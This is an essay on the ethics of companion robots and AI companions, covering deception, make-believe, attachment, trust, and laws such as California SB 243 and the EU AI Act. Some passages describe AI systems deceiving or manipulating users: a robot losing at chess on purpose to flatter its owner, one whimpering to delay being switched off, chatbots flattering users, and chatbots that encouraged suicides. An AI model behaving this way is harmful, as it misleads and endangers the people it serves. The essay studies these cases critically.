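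The Japanese science fiction writer 草野 (Kusano, 2022), in *ソーシャルロボット倫理へのフィクション論的アプローチ*, explains that Rodogno places these feelings in a "non-serious" mode of thought, which is disconnected from a person's other beliefs. When something important happens, such as a robot becoming dangerous, the person switches to a serious mode. Rodogno also argues that even if feelings about fiction are irrational, hardly anyone thinks novels are unethical for that reason, so the same irrationality should not count against robots.

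Kusano is not convinced, mainly because users may not know that they are in a non-serious mode. A community that takes a myth for history is not engaging with fiction, however much the myth stirs its imagination. A reader whose feelings about a novel lead her astray can correct herself by remembering that it is a novel, but a robot's user can't do the same if it never occurred to her that she was dealing with a fiction.

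Kusano adds that a page or a screen separates an imaginary world from the real one, which provides a last safeguard when people become too absorbed. A robot moves around in the same room as its user, without that barrier, so it could present fiction as fact, like a drama disguised as a documentary.

Rodogno's reply seems to succeed for Marta, whose feelings do not depend on any misrepresentation. It does not show that all owners are like her, and Kusano is right that showing this would take psychological research. Sony's slogan also fits poorly with the view that Aibo is an invitation to pretend, since a company that wanted people to pretend would not tell them that the robot's emotions are real.

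### Deceiving without meaning to

A manufacturer might reply that it never meant anyone to believe its robot was alive. The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper hold that deception requires intentionally creating false beliefs, and that PARO can comfort people without anyone trying to convince them that it is a real seal.

Other robot ethicists argue that there can be deception without intent, and that we can see this by looking at the deceived rather than the deceiver. The viceroy butterfly is edible, but birds leave it alone because its markings resemble those of the monarch, which they recognise as inedible. The birds are fooled, although no one intended to fool them. Similarly, some people with dementia come to believe that a baby doll is a real baby, although its makers meant it as a toy for children. They try to feed it, and some give up their own bed so that it can sleep.

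These two examples are less alike than they seem. If a swimmer mistakes a floating log for a crocodile, it would be odd to say that anything deceived her. The butterfly is different, since its markings exist because they fool birds. The doll looks like a baby so that children can pretend it is one, and it would work just as well if nobody ever believed it was.

So it is useful to ask how much the effect of a robot's lifelike features depends on users believing that the robot has a mind. PARO's coo can please someone who knows what PARO is. A robot that told its owner it would suffer unless she renewed her subscription would probably earn more from people who believed it. That robot is more like the butterfly, whatever its designers intended.

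Whether we call the doll deceptive or merely misleading probably doesn't matter much, because the person who gives up her bed is equally mistaken either way. Intention matters more for deciding how much to blame the makers, though a maker may have been able to foresee a false belief it did not intend. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (2020), a field study with older adults, counts deception as intentional once the deceiver is aware that certain features will raise false expectations. On that definition, a company could deceive its first customers unintentionally and then read their letters asking whether the robot puppy gets lonely. If it kept selling the puppy unchanged, it would be deceiving later customers intentionally.

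### Danaher's three kinds

The philosopher John Danaher does not make a false belief part of the definition. According to Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, robotic deception occurs when a robot uses a signal in a way that violates the norms people associate with it, and this serves some ulterior end, whether the robot's own or somebody else's. Danaher then distinguishes three kinds by what the signal is about:

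- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the robot. For example, a medical robot might exaggerate a patient's illness to sell unnecessary treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, such as sadness.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot does have. For example, its eyes might turn away politely while a concealed camera goes on recording.

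The make-believe defence concerns only superficial states. Pretending that a robot is shy does not tell its user about a hidden camera.

*The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* (Sætra, 2020) gives an example that combines two of the kinds. A companion robot can play chess at a superhuman level, but its makers program it to lose narrowly to its owner and to act frustrated and awed when it does. The owner might know that the frustration is fictional and enjoy it. But the robot has still deceived him if he believes that he is good enough to beat it.

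Danaher thinks superficial state deception is usually not deception, because he accepts *ethical behaviourism*, the view that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has about another's inner states, at least for ethical purposes. Danaher knows his own feelings for his partner directly, but she can judge them only by how he acts. If a robot consistently behaves as though it loves someone, then other things being equal that person should respond as if it does, even after learning that it has no biological brain.

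Danaher would say that a robot doesn't deceive its owner because the owner may be justified in believing what it tells her about its feelings, while Sweeney would say that it doesn't deceive her because she doesn't believe what it tells her. These defences can't both apply to the same owner and the same feeling.

Ethical behaviourism seems to set aside relevant evidence about where behaviour comes from. If someone learns that a parrot says "I love you" because its previous owner taught it to, she has a reason to doubt that it is reporting its feelings, even if it says so every morning. People who know that a robot's makers chose its affectionate remarks have a similar reason for doubt. Danaher does require behaviour to be rich and consistent, and says that painting eyes on a robot should not persuade anyone that it can see. This requirement would rule out some cases, such as a robot that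 says it spent the day missing its owner when it was switched off from nine until six, because that claim does not fit the rest of its behaviour.

According to *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), researchers remain divided over whether robots deceive users by displaying emotion. Defenders say these displays are not deceptive if the robot presents them consistently in suitable contexts and its design sets proper expectations about its real abilities. The make-believe defence requires something close to the second condition, because a user with proper expectations knows what she would be pretending.

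### People who know better and respond anyway

Unlike Danaher, Sætra thinks that simulated emotion is deceptive even when it does not fool anyone in the ordinary sense. In *full deception*, a person believes that the robot is real. In *partial deception*, she knows it is a machine but still responds to it emotionally and socially, for example by hesitating to hurt it. If partial deception counts as deception, the first premise of the make-believe defence is false.

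Sætra argues that these responses are not always willing, although some people would describe them as a willing suspension of disbelief. People respond to fake eyes, for example, presumably without having decided to pretend anything. In one study, putting up a poster of a pair of eyes made people behave more considerately. When people mistreated a Finnish company's library robot, the company stuck googly eyes on it, and people became kinder to it.

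This shows that people can respond involuntarily, but not that they are deceived. We wouldn't normally say that the Müller-Lyer drawing is still deceiving someone who has measured its lines. Danaher reports that Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel draw the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. They argue that humanlike cues need not be dishonest, because the cues trigger immediate emotional reactions and so can work without any false belief.

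But Sætra identifies a problem that the make-believe defence does not solve. Suppose a robot whimpers whenever its owner reaches for the off switch, and she stays up half an hour later than she meant to every night. Even if she knows what the whimper is, it influences her in a way she did not choose and might resent if she thought about it. "Manipulation" seems a better word for this than "deception". A robot's makers can therefore be honest about what it is and still treat its owner badly.

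### When an invitation to pretend is honest

A theatre invites people to pretend, and hardly anyone accuses it of deception. Three features seem to make the invitation honest, and a companion robot can have or lack each one.

First, the user must be able to tell fiction from fact. She needs to know that the robot is a machine and which of its remarks, such as a battery warning, are about the real world.

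The user also has to be able to leave the fiction. A reader can do this by closing the book. Leaving is harder if the robot pleads with her to stay, or if the same robot reminds her to take her tablets, so that she can't switch off the character without losing the reminders.

Finally, she gets a true answer when she asks sincerely. An actor playing a doctor may prescribe whatever the script requires, but if someone in the audience collapses and an usher asks whether he is really a doctor, he has to say no.

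Only the first condition is strictly necessary for avoiding deception about the robot's feelings. The third helps people who have begun to lose track of the pretence, and the second protects them from manipulation. Since all three depend partly on the user, the same robot can deceive one person and not another.

Marta is a healthy adult, and her Aibo does fairly well because she can distinguish its imagined moods from its battery level, put it in a cupboard, and find out how it works. Sony's old claim about "real emotions" was a false answer to a sincere question, but she seems not to have believed it. An adult who did believe it would have a fair complaint against Sony, even if most customers took the claim as a joke.

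Four-year-olds can usually tell a pretend dog from a real one, but studies suggest that they readily attribute thoughts and feelings to a robotic dog. So a child of this age probably does not meet the first condition. She can leave the game, probably more easily than many adults, unless the robot acts upset when she puts it down.

If a child asks whether her robot puppy really loves her, she will probably ask the puppy or a parent. A parent can say that it is a toy and that people made it to say nice things. A puppy that answers "Yes, I really do" makes this harder, and a toy that can answer her question seems to raise a new ethical issue. In 2002, Sparrow considered My Real Baby, a robotic doll with 15 "emotional states", and thought that the step from an ordinary doll to an interactive one did not yet raise new ethical issues in itself.

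Most people don't object when parents deceive small children about Father Christmas. Parents choose that story, know what is in it and can end it when the child seems ready. They have much less control over a talking toy, since they may not hear what it says.

Suppose a woman with dementia takes PARO for a live seal. She is not pretending, so the make-believe defence does not apply to her. In *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* (2019), an interview study with professionals, one participant reported seeing people with dementia take pet-shaped or baby-shaped robots to be real. Another participant, a doctor, worried that using the robots meant deceiving people.

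The review *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations* (2024) lists two other mistakes that people with such disorders may make. They may think the robot's emotions are authentic, or misunderstand what controls it, for instance by supposing that a doctor reads what they type to a medical chatbot. The review also mentions that some older adults may fear that their robot will forget them while they are away from home. The last two examples could have worse consequences than mistaking PARO for a seal, because a patient may rely on medical attention she is not getting, and an older adult may become anxious about going out.

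A carer who hands over PARO without comment may not be saying anything false. If the woman asks whether the seal is alive, the carer can tell her the truth, change the subject or say yes. Telling her the truth once might be fine, but repeating it every afternoon, when she has forgotten the last explanation and it upsets her, seems unkind and would not correct her belief for long.

Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, point out that caregivers often have to use misdirection or white lies to provide necessary care. So the realistic comparison is with human care that already involves some deception. But a carer can notice that a story has begun to distress someone and drop it, which PARO can't do.

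If giving her PARO is justified, it must be because it does her good and she would not have objected. Sparrow and Sparrow, who oppose robot companions, usefully propose asking older people who are fully informed and have real alternatives whether they would want robots in these roles. They expect most to say no. People in the early stages of dementia could say whether they would want a robotic seal later on, even if they might then think it was alive. Some would probably find the idea humiliating and others would not mind, and carers could respect both answers.

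It also matters what the false belief leads her to do. If she strokes the seal and calls it a good boy, the mistake does her little harm. But if she saves her dinner for it, or lies awake because it has not eaten, the carers should take it away or find some way to reassure her.

Robots that imitate particular people seem worse. In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* (2025), a suggestion to give the robot Pepper the voice of a user's loved one troubled professional caregivers, who called it fake and deceptive. A woman who mistakes Pepper for her son may believe that he has visited and may stop asking why he doesn't, whereas mistaking PARO for a seal gives her no false belief about anyone she knows.

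Whether a robot deceives its user by saying "I love you" depends on whether the user takes the words as a sincere report. Andreas Matthias, who has written on robots in health care, argues that such a machine is necessarily involved in deception because it lacks the corresponding mental state. But most actors who say the line on stage also lack that state, and they don't deceive their audience.

Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, whose account Danaher builds on, explain this by saying that conversations have standing norms. In most conversations people expect the truth, but in some they put politeness or rapport first. With a robot in someone's living room, it may be unclear which norms apply, because the same robot also gives factual information, such as weather forecasts, and nothing like the dimming of lights in a theatre signals that a pretence has begun.

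If the owner already thinks of the robot puppy's feelings as a story, "I missed you" is part of that story. If she stops and asks "Did you really?", the puppy should not say yes. If she is asking playfully, a true answer may spoil the moment slightly, but she can start playing again. The puppy often can't tell whether she is sincere, and if she is, she may act on a false answer. The company could help by giving her a way to ask that is clearly outside the fiction, such as a separate voice that never plays the character.

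The timing of the remark also matters. "I missed you" is a sweet thing for a robot puppy to say when its owner comes home. But if it says "I'll miss you" each time she picks up her coat, she may find it harder to leave, even if she knows the robot won't miss her.

### What the law requires

Disclosure is the obvious remedy for a false belief. British research funders published a principle, as guidance rather than law, that makers should not design robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users and should make clear that the robots are machines. Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, points out that the principle depends heavily on what counts as deceptive. On Sparrow and Sparrow's view, it could rule out every companion robot.

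California's law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that converse in ordinary language, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. The definition does not exclude systems with bodies, so it seems to cover a talking robot puppy that remembers its owner, and may cover a talking toy. PARO, which does not converse, seems to fall outside it. The law exempts voice-controlled speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

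The operator must disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. This will rarely apply to a robot puppy, which hardly anyone would mistake for a human. The duty is stricter when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must then tell the user that they are dealing with AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

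The European Union's AI Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. This duty can cover robots and toys as well as software on a screen. But it does not apply where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances, and a maker might argue that everyone knows a talking plush dog is not a real dog. The Act also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age or disability in ways that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. This ban is closer to Sætra's worry about manipulation than the disclosure duty is.

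China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025 that went further in some respects. Providers would have to tell users prominently that they are dealing with AI, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. The rules would also forbid services that simulate an elderly user's relatives, which would presumably rule out giving Pepper the voice of a user's son. The draft covers both products and services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally, so it could apply to talking robots and toys.

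A user learns from these disclosures that she is dealing with AI and not a person, but not whether the AI feels anything. Since real puppies aren't human, a child could hear every three hours that her robot puppy isn't human and still believe that it is sad when she leaves.

### Whether reminders work

Matthias Scheutz suggested a legal requirement that robots continually remind people that they are machines without emotions. Critics doubt that this would prevent attachment, and think it might spoil the comfort some people get from robot pets.

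Some evidence suggests that disclosure changes how people behave. Sætra cites a study in which people played prisoner's dilemma games with software bots. In these games, each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. People cooperated more with bots that did not disclose what they were. But we can infer little about companion robots from this, because the disclosure was new to the players and probably corrected a false belief about who they were playing with, whereas Marta has no such belief.

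Being told the facts seems to affect people's feelings less when they already know them. This seems true of the participants in Kate Darling's workshop who were uneasy when the Pleo whimpered, and of Lisa, who felt guilty towards ChatGPT. These cases are only suggestive, because neither compares people who were reminded of the facts with people who were not.

Reminders are meant to correct false beliefs, so an owner's continued fondness for her robot does not show that they failed. She may have had no false beliefs to begin with. A better test would be whether reminders change what people do, such as whether they rely on the robot in an emergency.

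Most adults would probably come to ignore frequent reminders as easily as cookie notices. A true answer when a user asks seems more useful, because that is when she wants to know. This would not help the woman who takes PARO for a seal, since PARO can't answer and she may not remember what her carer tells her.

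## Attachment, dependence and trust

An owner can have no false beliefs about her robot and still come to need it more than is good for her, just as a gambler can know the odds and still lose his house. If Marta knows that her Aibo feels nothing, she isn't deceived about its feelings, but her attachment to it could still harm her.

Someone who is attached to a companion is fond of it and would miss it, while someone who depends on it cannot easily manage without it, or lets it crowd out other things she needs. Sweeney quotes a woman in a home study of a robot that looked like a large rabbit. She had told the rabbit that she did not have much time to talk, because her son was coming and she had to give him priority. Telling her son not to come would have been more worrying, but giving him priority sounds like attachment without dependence.

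### What companion robots do for lonely people

Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025), in *Wired for companionship*, combined 19 studies of social robots with a total of 1,083 older adults. Loneliness fell by 0.59 of a standard deviation on average, which they consider large for research on ageing. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with a robot would be less lonely than about 72% of similar people without one.

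This is probably an overestimate. Many of the studies were small. A trial of Aibo in American nursing homes had 13 residents in each group, and a trial of PARO in New Zealand had 20. The largest PARO trial, in Taiwan, compared 58 people with 60. Small studies with disappointing results also seem to be missing from the literature. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash reply that the results may look lopsided simply because robots are unlikely to make people much lonelier. But the average would still be too high if several studies had found no effect and gone unpublished.

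The eight studies with control groups found a larger effect (0.88) than the eleven without (0.40). Mehrabi and Ghezelbash take this as a sign that rigorous tests show stronger benefits, but the margin of error on the larger figure runs from almost no effect to a very large one. Much of the difference may also come from one unusual trial, the only hospital study, which gave robotic cats to 18 patients in Turkey and found an effect nearly 1.9 standard deviations larger than the studies in people's homes did.

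The review gives little support to Sparrow's view that robot pets do people much good only through delusion. If he were right, we might expect people with dementia to benefit most, since they are the most likely to mistake a robot for a real animal. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found no significant difference between people with and without cognitive impairment, and the estimated benefit was smaller for people with impairment. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a ten-week PARO study in which people with milder impairment and less agitation gained more. Sparrow could reply that everyone else was unconsciously mistaken, but it is hard to see what evidence could count against that.

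The type of robot made no significant difference either, even though the review included voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large difference, and people can imagine a character for Alexa too. The result is therefore at most weak evidence that a cuddly body and an imagined character matter less than fictional dualism implies.

Results for newer robots are mixed. According to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, researchers gave an AI care robot to 30 older people who lived alone and compared them with 30 who did not get one. After two months, the robot group had improved more on loneliness, isolation and depression. Fifteen older adults who spent time with the robot LOVOT also became less lonely, but that study had no comparison group. Some users of another robot, Hyodol, reported slightly less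 loneliness, but the changes were not statistically significant.

It can also be hard to tell what the robot itself contributed. *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) describes a four-week trial with 73 lonely older people who lived alone in or near Tokyo. The robot, BOCCO emo, helped participants talk with human operators and relatives. If a participant in a trial like this becomes less lonely, it may be because she hears from her daughter more often.

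The longest trial length that Mehrabi and Ghezelbash report is twelve weeks. They say it is unclear whether the benefit lasts or fades as the novelty wears off. They also cite an earlier review that found no significant overall effect of social robots on depression, anxiety or quality of life. So companion robots probably make some older people less lonely for a while, but there is little evidence about what happens to someone who keeps one for years.

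### AI companions over weeks and months

AI companions also seem to relieve loneliness in the short term. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to one relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to an ordinary AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, people who texted an AI companion every day got less relief from loneliness than people who texted a randomly chosen human partner. The comparison was not quite fair, because those with human partners had first met them briefly in person.

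Longer studies are less encouraging. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with AI characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and came to use them more for companionship and tell them more about themselves. Users who sustained this pattern reported lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the start. But the link was weak, as people whose initial use was one standard deviation higher had well-being only about 0.03 of a standard deviation lower through this pattern.

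Zhang and colleagues conclude that heavy users fare worse mainly because they spend less time with other people in person, but their figures seem to support a smaller role for this explanation. Less time with other people accounted for a drop in well-being of about 0.02, while a further drop of 0.05 or 0.06 remained unexplained, although the unexplained part was not statistically significant. The second survey also measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time. A man whose friends have moved away may see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, without the chatbot having caused any of this.

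An experiment could help to separate these possibilities. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes a randomized study lasting several weeks, in which heavy or emotionally expressive use was associated with more loneliness and emotional reliance, while some other users got short-term relief. But if participants choose how much to use a chatbot, randomly assigning them to different chatbots does not show the effects of heavy use.

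How people use a companion may matter more than whether they have one. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports a survey in Guangzhou in which older adults who used AI for companionship were less lonely, especially if they had few human connections. But among these users, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. Again, loneliness may have caused the dependence rather than the reverse.

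In most of the robot studies, researchers gave older people a robot for a few weeks, whereas Zhang and colleagues followed people who had chosen to use a chatbot. The findings therefore do not show that robots are good for people and chatbots are bad for them. A talking robot has features of both products, and we do not know whether its long-term owners will fare more like the nursing-home residents or the heavy users of Character.AI.

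### Turkle's worry and the reply from fiction

Sherry Turkle's worry about robots starts from a comparison with dolls. A child imagines her doll's feelings and can decide that it is naughty today. A robot that asks for attention, or cries when she puts it down, seems to have feelings already. Turkle thinks the child responds to the robot's apparent needs instead of projecting needs onto it. She also worries that adults may come to prefer companions that seem to care about them but demand little in return.

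Many people feel sad when a robot "dies", which WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; 'simulated love is never love'* calls potentially worrisome. But people also feel sad when characters die in novels, and hardly anyone minds that the characters never loved them. A woman who rereads *Jane Eyre* every winter has not wasted her affection on Mr Rochester. Sweeney sees attachment to robots as a continuation of this attachment to fictional characters, and thinks it can make life better.

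Some users of AI companions describe what they do as a kind of fiction or pretence. Voinea and colleagues, who think people engage with chatbots as they do with fictional characters, quote a woman who said of her chatbot relationship, "It's kind of like reading romance books". Someone who used a chatbot that imitated a dead man said, "I just wanted to pretend it was really him". These people seem to know what they are doing, and it would be presumptuous to tell them they are confused.

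But people who know that a character is fictional can still come to harm. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports that more young men were killing themselves, as the novel's hero does. Such old reports are hard to check, but if they are accurate, the novel harmed readers who presumably knew that Goethe had made Werther up. Most novels don't harm most readers, but this may be due as much to what novels are like as to readers' belief that the characters are fictional.

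### How a companion differs from a novel

A character in a novel says the same things to every reader, whereas a talking companion can respond to events in the user's life. If a user has argued with her sister, discussing it with the companion may comfort her more than any novel could. But the companion may also take her side every time, since chatbots tend to flatter their users and agree with them too readily, as Voinea and colleagues point out.

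A companion also adapts to its user. Users can correct it when they dislike a response, and many companions remember what people tell them. After a year, it may suit its user better than any person does, because no person would put up with being corrected like that for so long. Turkle's concern about undemanding companions seems most plausible here. Someone used to such a companion might start to find her husband more tiresome, though the studies of loneliness don't test this directly.

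Novels have chapters and a last page, where readers can stop and think about what they have read. Even soap operas that run for decades stop between episodes. A chatbot is available at any hour, in an app that looks much like the one people use to message their friends. A robot is less intrusive in this respect because its owner can't easily take it to work, but this limit would disappear if its maker put the same character in a phone app.

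Finally, a companion that runs on a company's servers remains under the company's control. When Arthur Conan Doyle killed off Sherlock Holmes in 1893, many readers were upset, but they could ignore the new story and still had the earlier ones. A user whose companion changes in an update usually can't go back to the previous version.

### What people lose when a companion stops

Moxie was an $800 robot that the American company Embodied sold to help children, including autistic children, learn social and emotional skills. In December 2024, Embodied told customers that it was closing and expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Moxie could not work without the company's online services. AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children* reported that refunds and repairs would also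 end, although customers on payment plans still had to pay what they owed.

Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes videos of children crying as their parents tried to explain why Moxie would no longer speak to them. Embodied provided a letter to help parents explain. In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) studied the company's announcements and owners' reactions online, and found that Embodied had not planned a proper ending for the relationship, which left parents to deal with both the technical problems and the children's distress. AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last-minute open-sourcing effort* reports a late attempt to keep the robots running with open-source software.

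The children kept the robot's body but lost a routine and something that answered when they talked about their day. If Moxie's character exists only in a child's imagination, as Sweeney's phrase "entirely response-dependent" suggests, the child could in principle keep the character too, by continuing to imagine what Moxie would say. But Moxie had supplied most of its own words, and without them the child has to do all the imagining herself. These losses are real even for a child who knows that Moxie never felt anything.

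Adults can suffer similar losses. Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old in China who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. Several large Chinese companies then closed their companion services to comply with rules that took effect on July 15, 2026. Li cried for days and never got to say goodbye. Other users tried to bring their companions back by uploading old conversations to different apps.

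One of the companies, ByteDance, directed users to another of its apps, for creating AI characters and stories. Li said it was not the same, though it also offered interactive fiction. Her response does not show that she thought her boyfriend was real. Like someone who loses her only copy of *Jane Eyre* and does not want just any novel, Li had lost a particular character and her history with him, which an app for making new characters could not give her.

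Seeing a companion as fictional may make its loss easier to bear. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analysed discussions in online communities of AI companion users and found that strong anthropomorphism tended to go with intense grief, and that people who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. The link between anthropomorphism and grief fits the idea that remembering the fiction offers some protection, but people might also describe a companion in more human terms *because* they are grieving for it.

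Sony has handled the end of Aibo more gently. In June 2026 it announced that it would stop selling the robot dog in Japan but would still provide parts and repairs (The Straits Times, *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan*, 2026). By November, Aibo had sold out and Sony had stopped making it (Altoona Mirror, *Sony’s dog robot offers companionship*, 2026). The person who bought Marta's Aibo will need Sony's help if it breaks, but has not had to explain to a child why it suddenly stopped working.

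### Ladders, blackboards and Snowy

Philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance. Someone who climbs a ladder relies on it to hold her. If it breaks, she may be hurt and annoyed, but it would be odd for her to feel betrayed, because the ladder made no commitment to her. Richard Holton holds that trusting someone means relying on them with a readiness to feel betrayed if they let you down. On this view, trusting a robot looks like a mistake.

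Mark Coeckelbergh disagrees, as Sweeney reports. He thinks that robots need not really be agents for people to trust them, as long as they appear to be and are "good players in the social game", and that creating such appearances supports trust rather than undermining it. This seems right about how people come to trust robots. But con artists are good players in the social game too, so his account does not tell us when people *should* trust a robot.

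Jonathan Tallant separates these questions with the story of Wiley, a five-year-old whose sister tricks him into thinking his blackboard is communicating with him. When Wiley finds out, he will blame and resent the blackboard, much as he would a person who had let him down. Tallant concludes that Wiley did trust the blackboard but should not have, because it was not an agent.

Sweeney sets out an argument that people who trust robots make a similar mistake. It has five premises:

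1. People's social interactions with robots lead them to trust the robots.
2. The interactions do this because designers make robots imitate the behaviour by which humans win each other's trust.
3. In humans, this behaviour is fairly reliable evidence of a cooperative attitude.
4. In robots, it is no evidence of a cooperative attitude.
5. People who trust robots wrongly assume that it is sufficient evidence of one.

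The conclusion is that people are not warranted in trusting social robots. Sweeney denies the fifth premise. Wiley believes his blackboard has a mind, whereas Sweeney thinks users of social robots know that the robots' friendliness does not express an attitude.

This is an empirical claim, and it is probably false of some users. De Ruiter's interviews suggest that even adults devoted to a chatbot can have trouble holding on to this knowledge. Even if Sweeney is right about everyone, denying the fifth premise removes one reason to think trust in robots is unwarranted, but gives no reason to think it is warranted. Similarly, someone who trusts a stranger for no reason may be unwise to lend him her car, even if she isn't misreading his behaviour.

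Sweeney therefore suggests that the product's reliability could support the trust instead. She imagines owning Snowy, an affectionate PARO that, unlike real ones, offers "engaging dialogue". She then imagines reading that the manufacturer has fitted PAROs with a device that records private conversations, which are sold to a marketing company. Sweeney says she would probably withdraw her trust, even though Snowy would be as sweet as before.

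The example shows why a robot's charm is poor evidence that it is safe. A human con artist may give himself away because he has intentions to hide, but a robot can act affectionate while passing on its owner's conversations, with no inner tension that could show in its behaviour. An owner who wants to know whether a robot like Snowy is safe has to find out about the product, because watching the robot more closely will not help.

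It is less clear that Sweeney has the right test of reliability. She says a product is reliable if it works as its maker advertises and does nothing else. But the maker might disclose the recording on page 30 of the terms and conditions. The PARO would then arguably count as reliable, even though a marketing company had heard its owner talk about her divorce.

Embodied promoted its robot Moxie as endlessly compassionate and patient, but Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* points out that the robot's privacy policy asked parents to teach their children never to provide personal information without permission. A child who followed this advice could hardly have confided in Moxie.

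Reliability also has to include whether the robot will keep working. In November 2024, a parent could have checked that Moxie worked exactly as advertised without learning anything about the finances of its maker, Embodied.

### Whether what remains is trust

If Snowy is a fictional character, it seems odd that a hidden microphone should make *her* less trustworthy, since in the story she may know nothing about it. Similarly, a reader who learns that an e-book company is selling her reading history has no reason to think worse of a character like Mr Rochester.

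It seems clearer to say that the owner makes believe that she trusts Snowy, while actually relying on the machine. If she trusts anyone, it is the people at the company, who have made her promises they could break. Sweeney comes close to this when she says that evidence against the production company should undermine trust in the character. But the company is more than a source of evidence about the product, because it is the only party in her example that could betray anyone.

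In 2023, the company behind Replika disabled its erotic role-play features. Many paying users felt betrayed by both their Replikas and the company, according to *AI Gossip* (2025). The company was responding to concerns about children, so users' anger at it may or may not have been fair. But the company was at least a suitable target for resentment because, unlike the Replikas, it had a choice.

Sweeney could reply that users' attitude towards the character feels like trust and has the same effects. One participant in the study of the robotic rabbit said, "I only trusted it when it believed me". This is weak evidence, because people also say that they trust their brakes. The attitude still matters, though, because it has effects outside the pretence. Marta can imagine telling Mr Rochester a secret without anyone else learning it, but telling a talking robot means saying it aloud near a microphone.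 Similarly, she may only be pretending that the robot is a wise old friend, but she could really stop taking her tablets because it told her to.

People can safely enjoy make-believe trust in a robot only if they can keep it from influencing decisions that depend on real trustworthiness. Before confiding in her robot, an owner could usefully ask herself whether she would be willing to tell the company behind it the same thing.

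### Novelists, game developers and chatbot companies

Voinea and colleagues ask who is responsible when an interaction with a fictional character leads to harm. They begin with real cases, including a Belgian man who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to, and a teenager who killed himself after talking to a chatbot version of Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*.

Under a fairly undemanding standard, people are responsible for harm their actions or creations contribute to if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it. Goethe chose every word of *Werther*, but once it was in print he had little control over how people read it, and he couldn't tell which readers were in trouble. Game developers can do more. For example, Riot Games used data about *League of Legends* players to identify abusive behaviour and intervene.

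AI companies have less control over what their characters say than Goethe had, but they can step in while people are using the chatbot. They can also foresee general kinds of harm, such as unhealthy attachment, without knowing which users will suffer them. So by this standard they can be responsible even for harmful words that nobody at the company wrote or intended.

Voinea and colleagues argue that many companies have designed "leaky" fiction, which makes the boundary with reality hard to keep in view. This is their reply to the possible defence that adults know they are dealing with fiction. A chatbot that tells a user how much it missed her yesterday draws on the norms of real friendship, and she may feel that she ought to write more often. A company that benefits from this is in a poor position to blame her for forgetting that the chatbot's words were fiction.

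This is a convincing case for a duty to take care, but it doesn't show what caused any particular death, since someone may turn to a chatbot because he is already in despair. It also applies more strongly to some companions than to others. If PARO's maker has no connection to the robot after the sale, it is in much the same position as Goethe, whereas a company that runs a talking robot on its own servers is in much the same position as a chatbot company.

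The proposed remedies have drawbacks. Voinea and colleagues recommend clearer reminders that the character is fictional, tools that show people how much time they spend with it, and limits on memory and personalization. They also want companies to monitor conversations for signs of distress. But to do this, a company has to process the confidences that Sweeney did not want Snowy to pass on. Looking for signs of suicidal thoughts is importantly different from selling conversations to marketers, but the owner has to trust the company to do only the first.

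Changing a companion to protect its users can also hurt them. Voinea and colleagues cite Replika as an example of a company responding to harm, since it restricted erotic role-play after reports that its chatbots were sexually harassing people. The restrictions left other users grieving. Voinea and colleagues also say a company should sometimes withdraw a chatbot altogether. That may be right if the chatbot is dangerous enough, but the company should give users warning and a chance to say goodbye where it safely can.

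A companion robot that ran entirely on its own hardware would avoid some of these problems. It would not need to send its owner's secrets anywhere, and it would not stop working if its maker went bankrupt. But if it began encouraging her to harm herself, nobody at the company would know or be able to stop it.

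## What the make-believe account implies for how robots may be treated

Suppose the man who bought Marta's Aibo smashes it with a hammer and posts the video online. He owns the robot, and if it has no mind, he has not hurt it. On Sweeney's view, viewers who wince are feeling for a fictional character, which is no reason to give the robot rights. Many of them will still think he did something wrong. Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (2023) points out that respect for property does not explain this, because people can also be disturbed when someone abuses their own robot.

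### Why feelings for robots might matter

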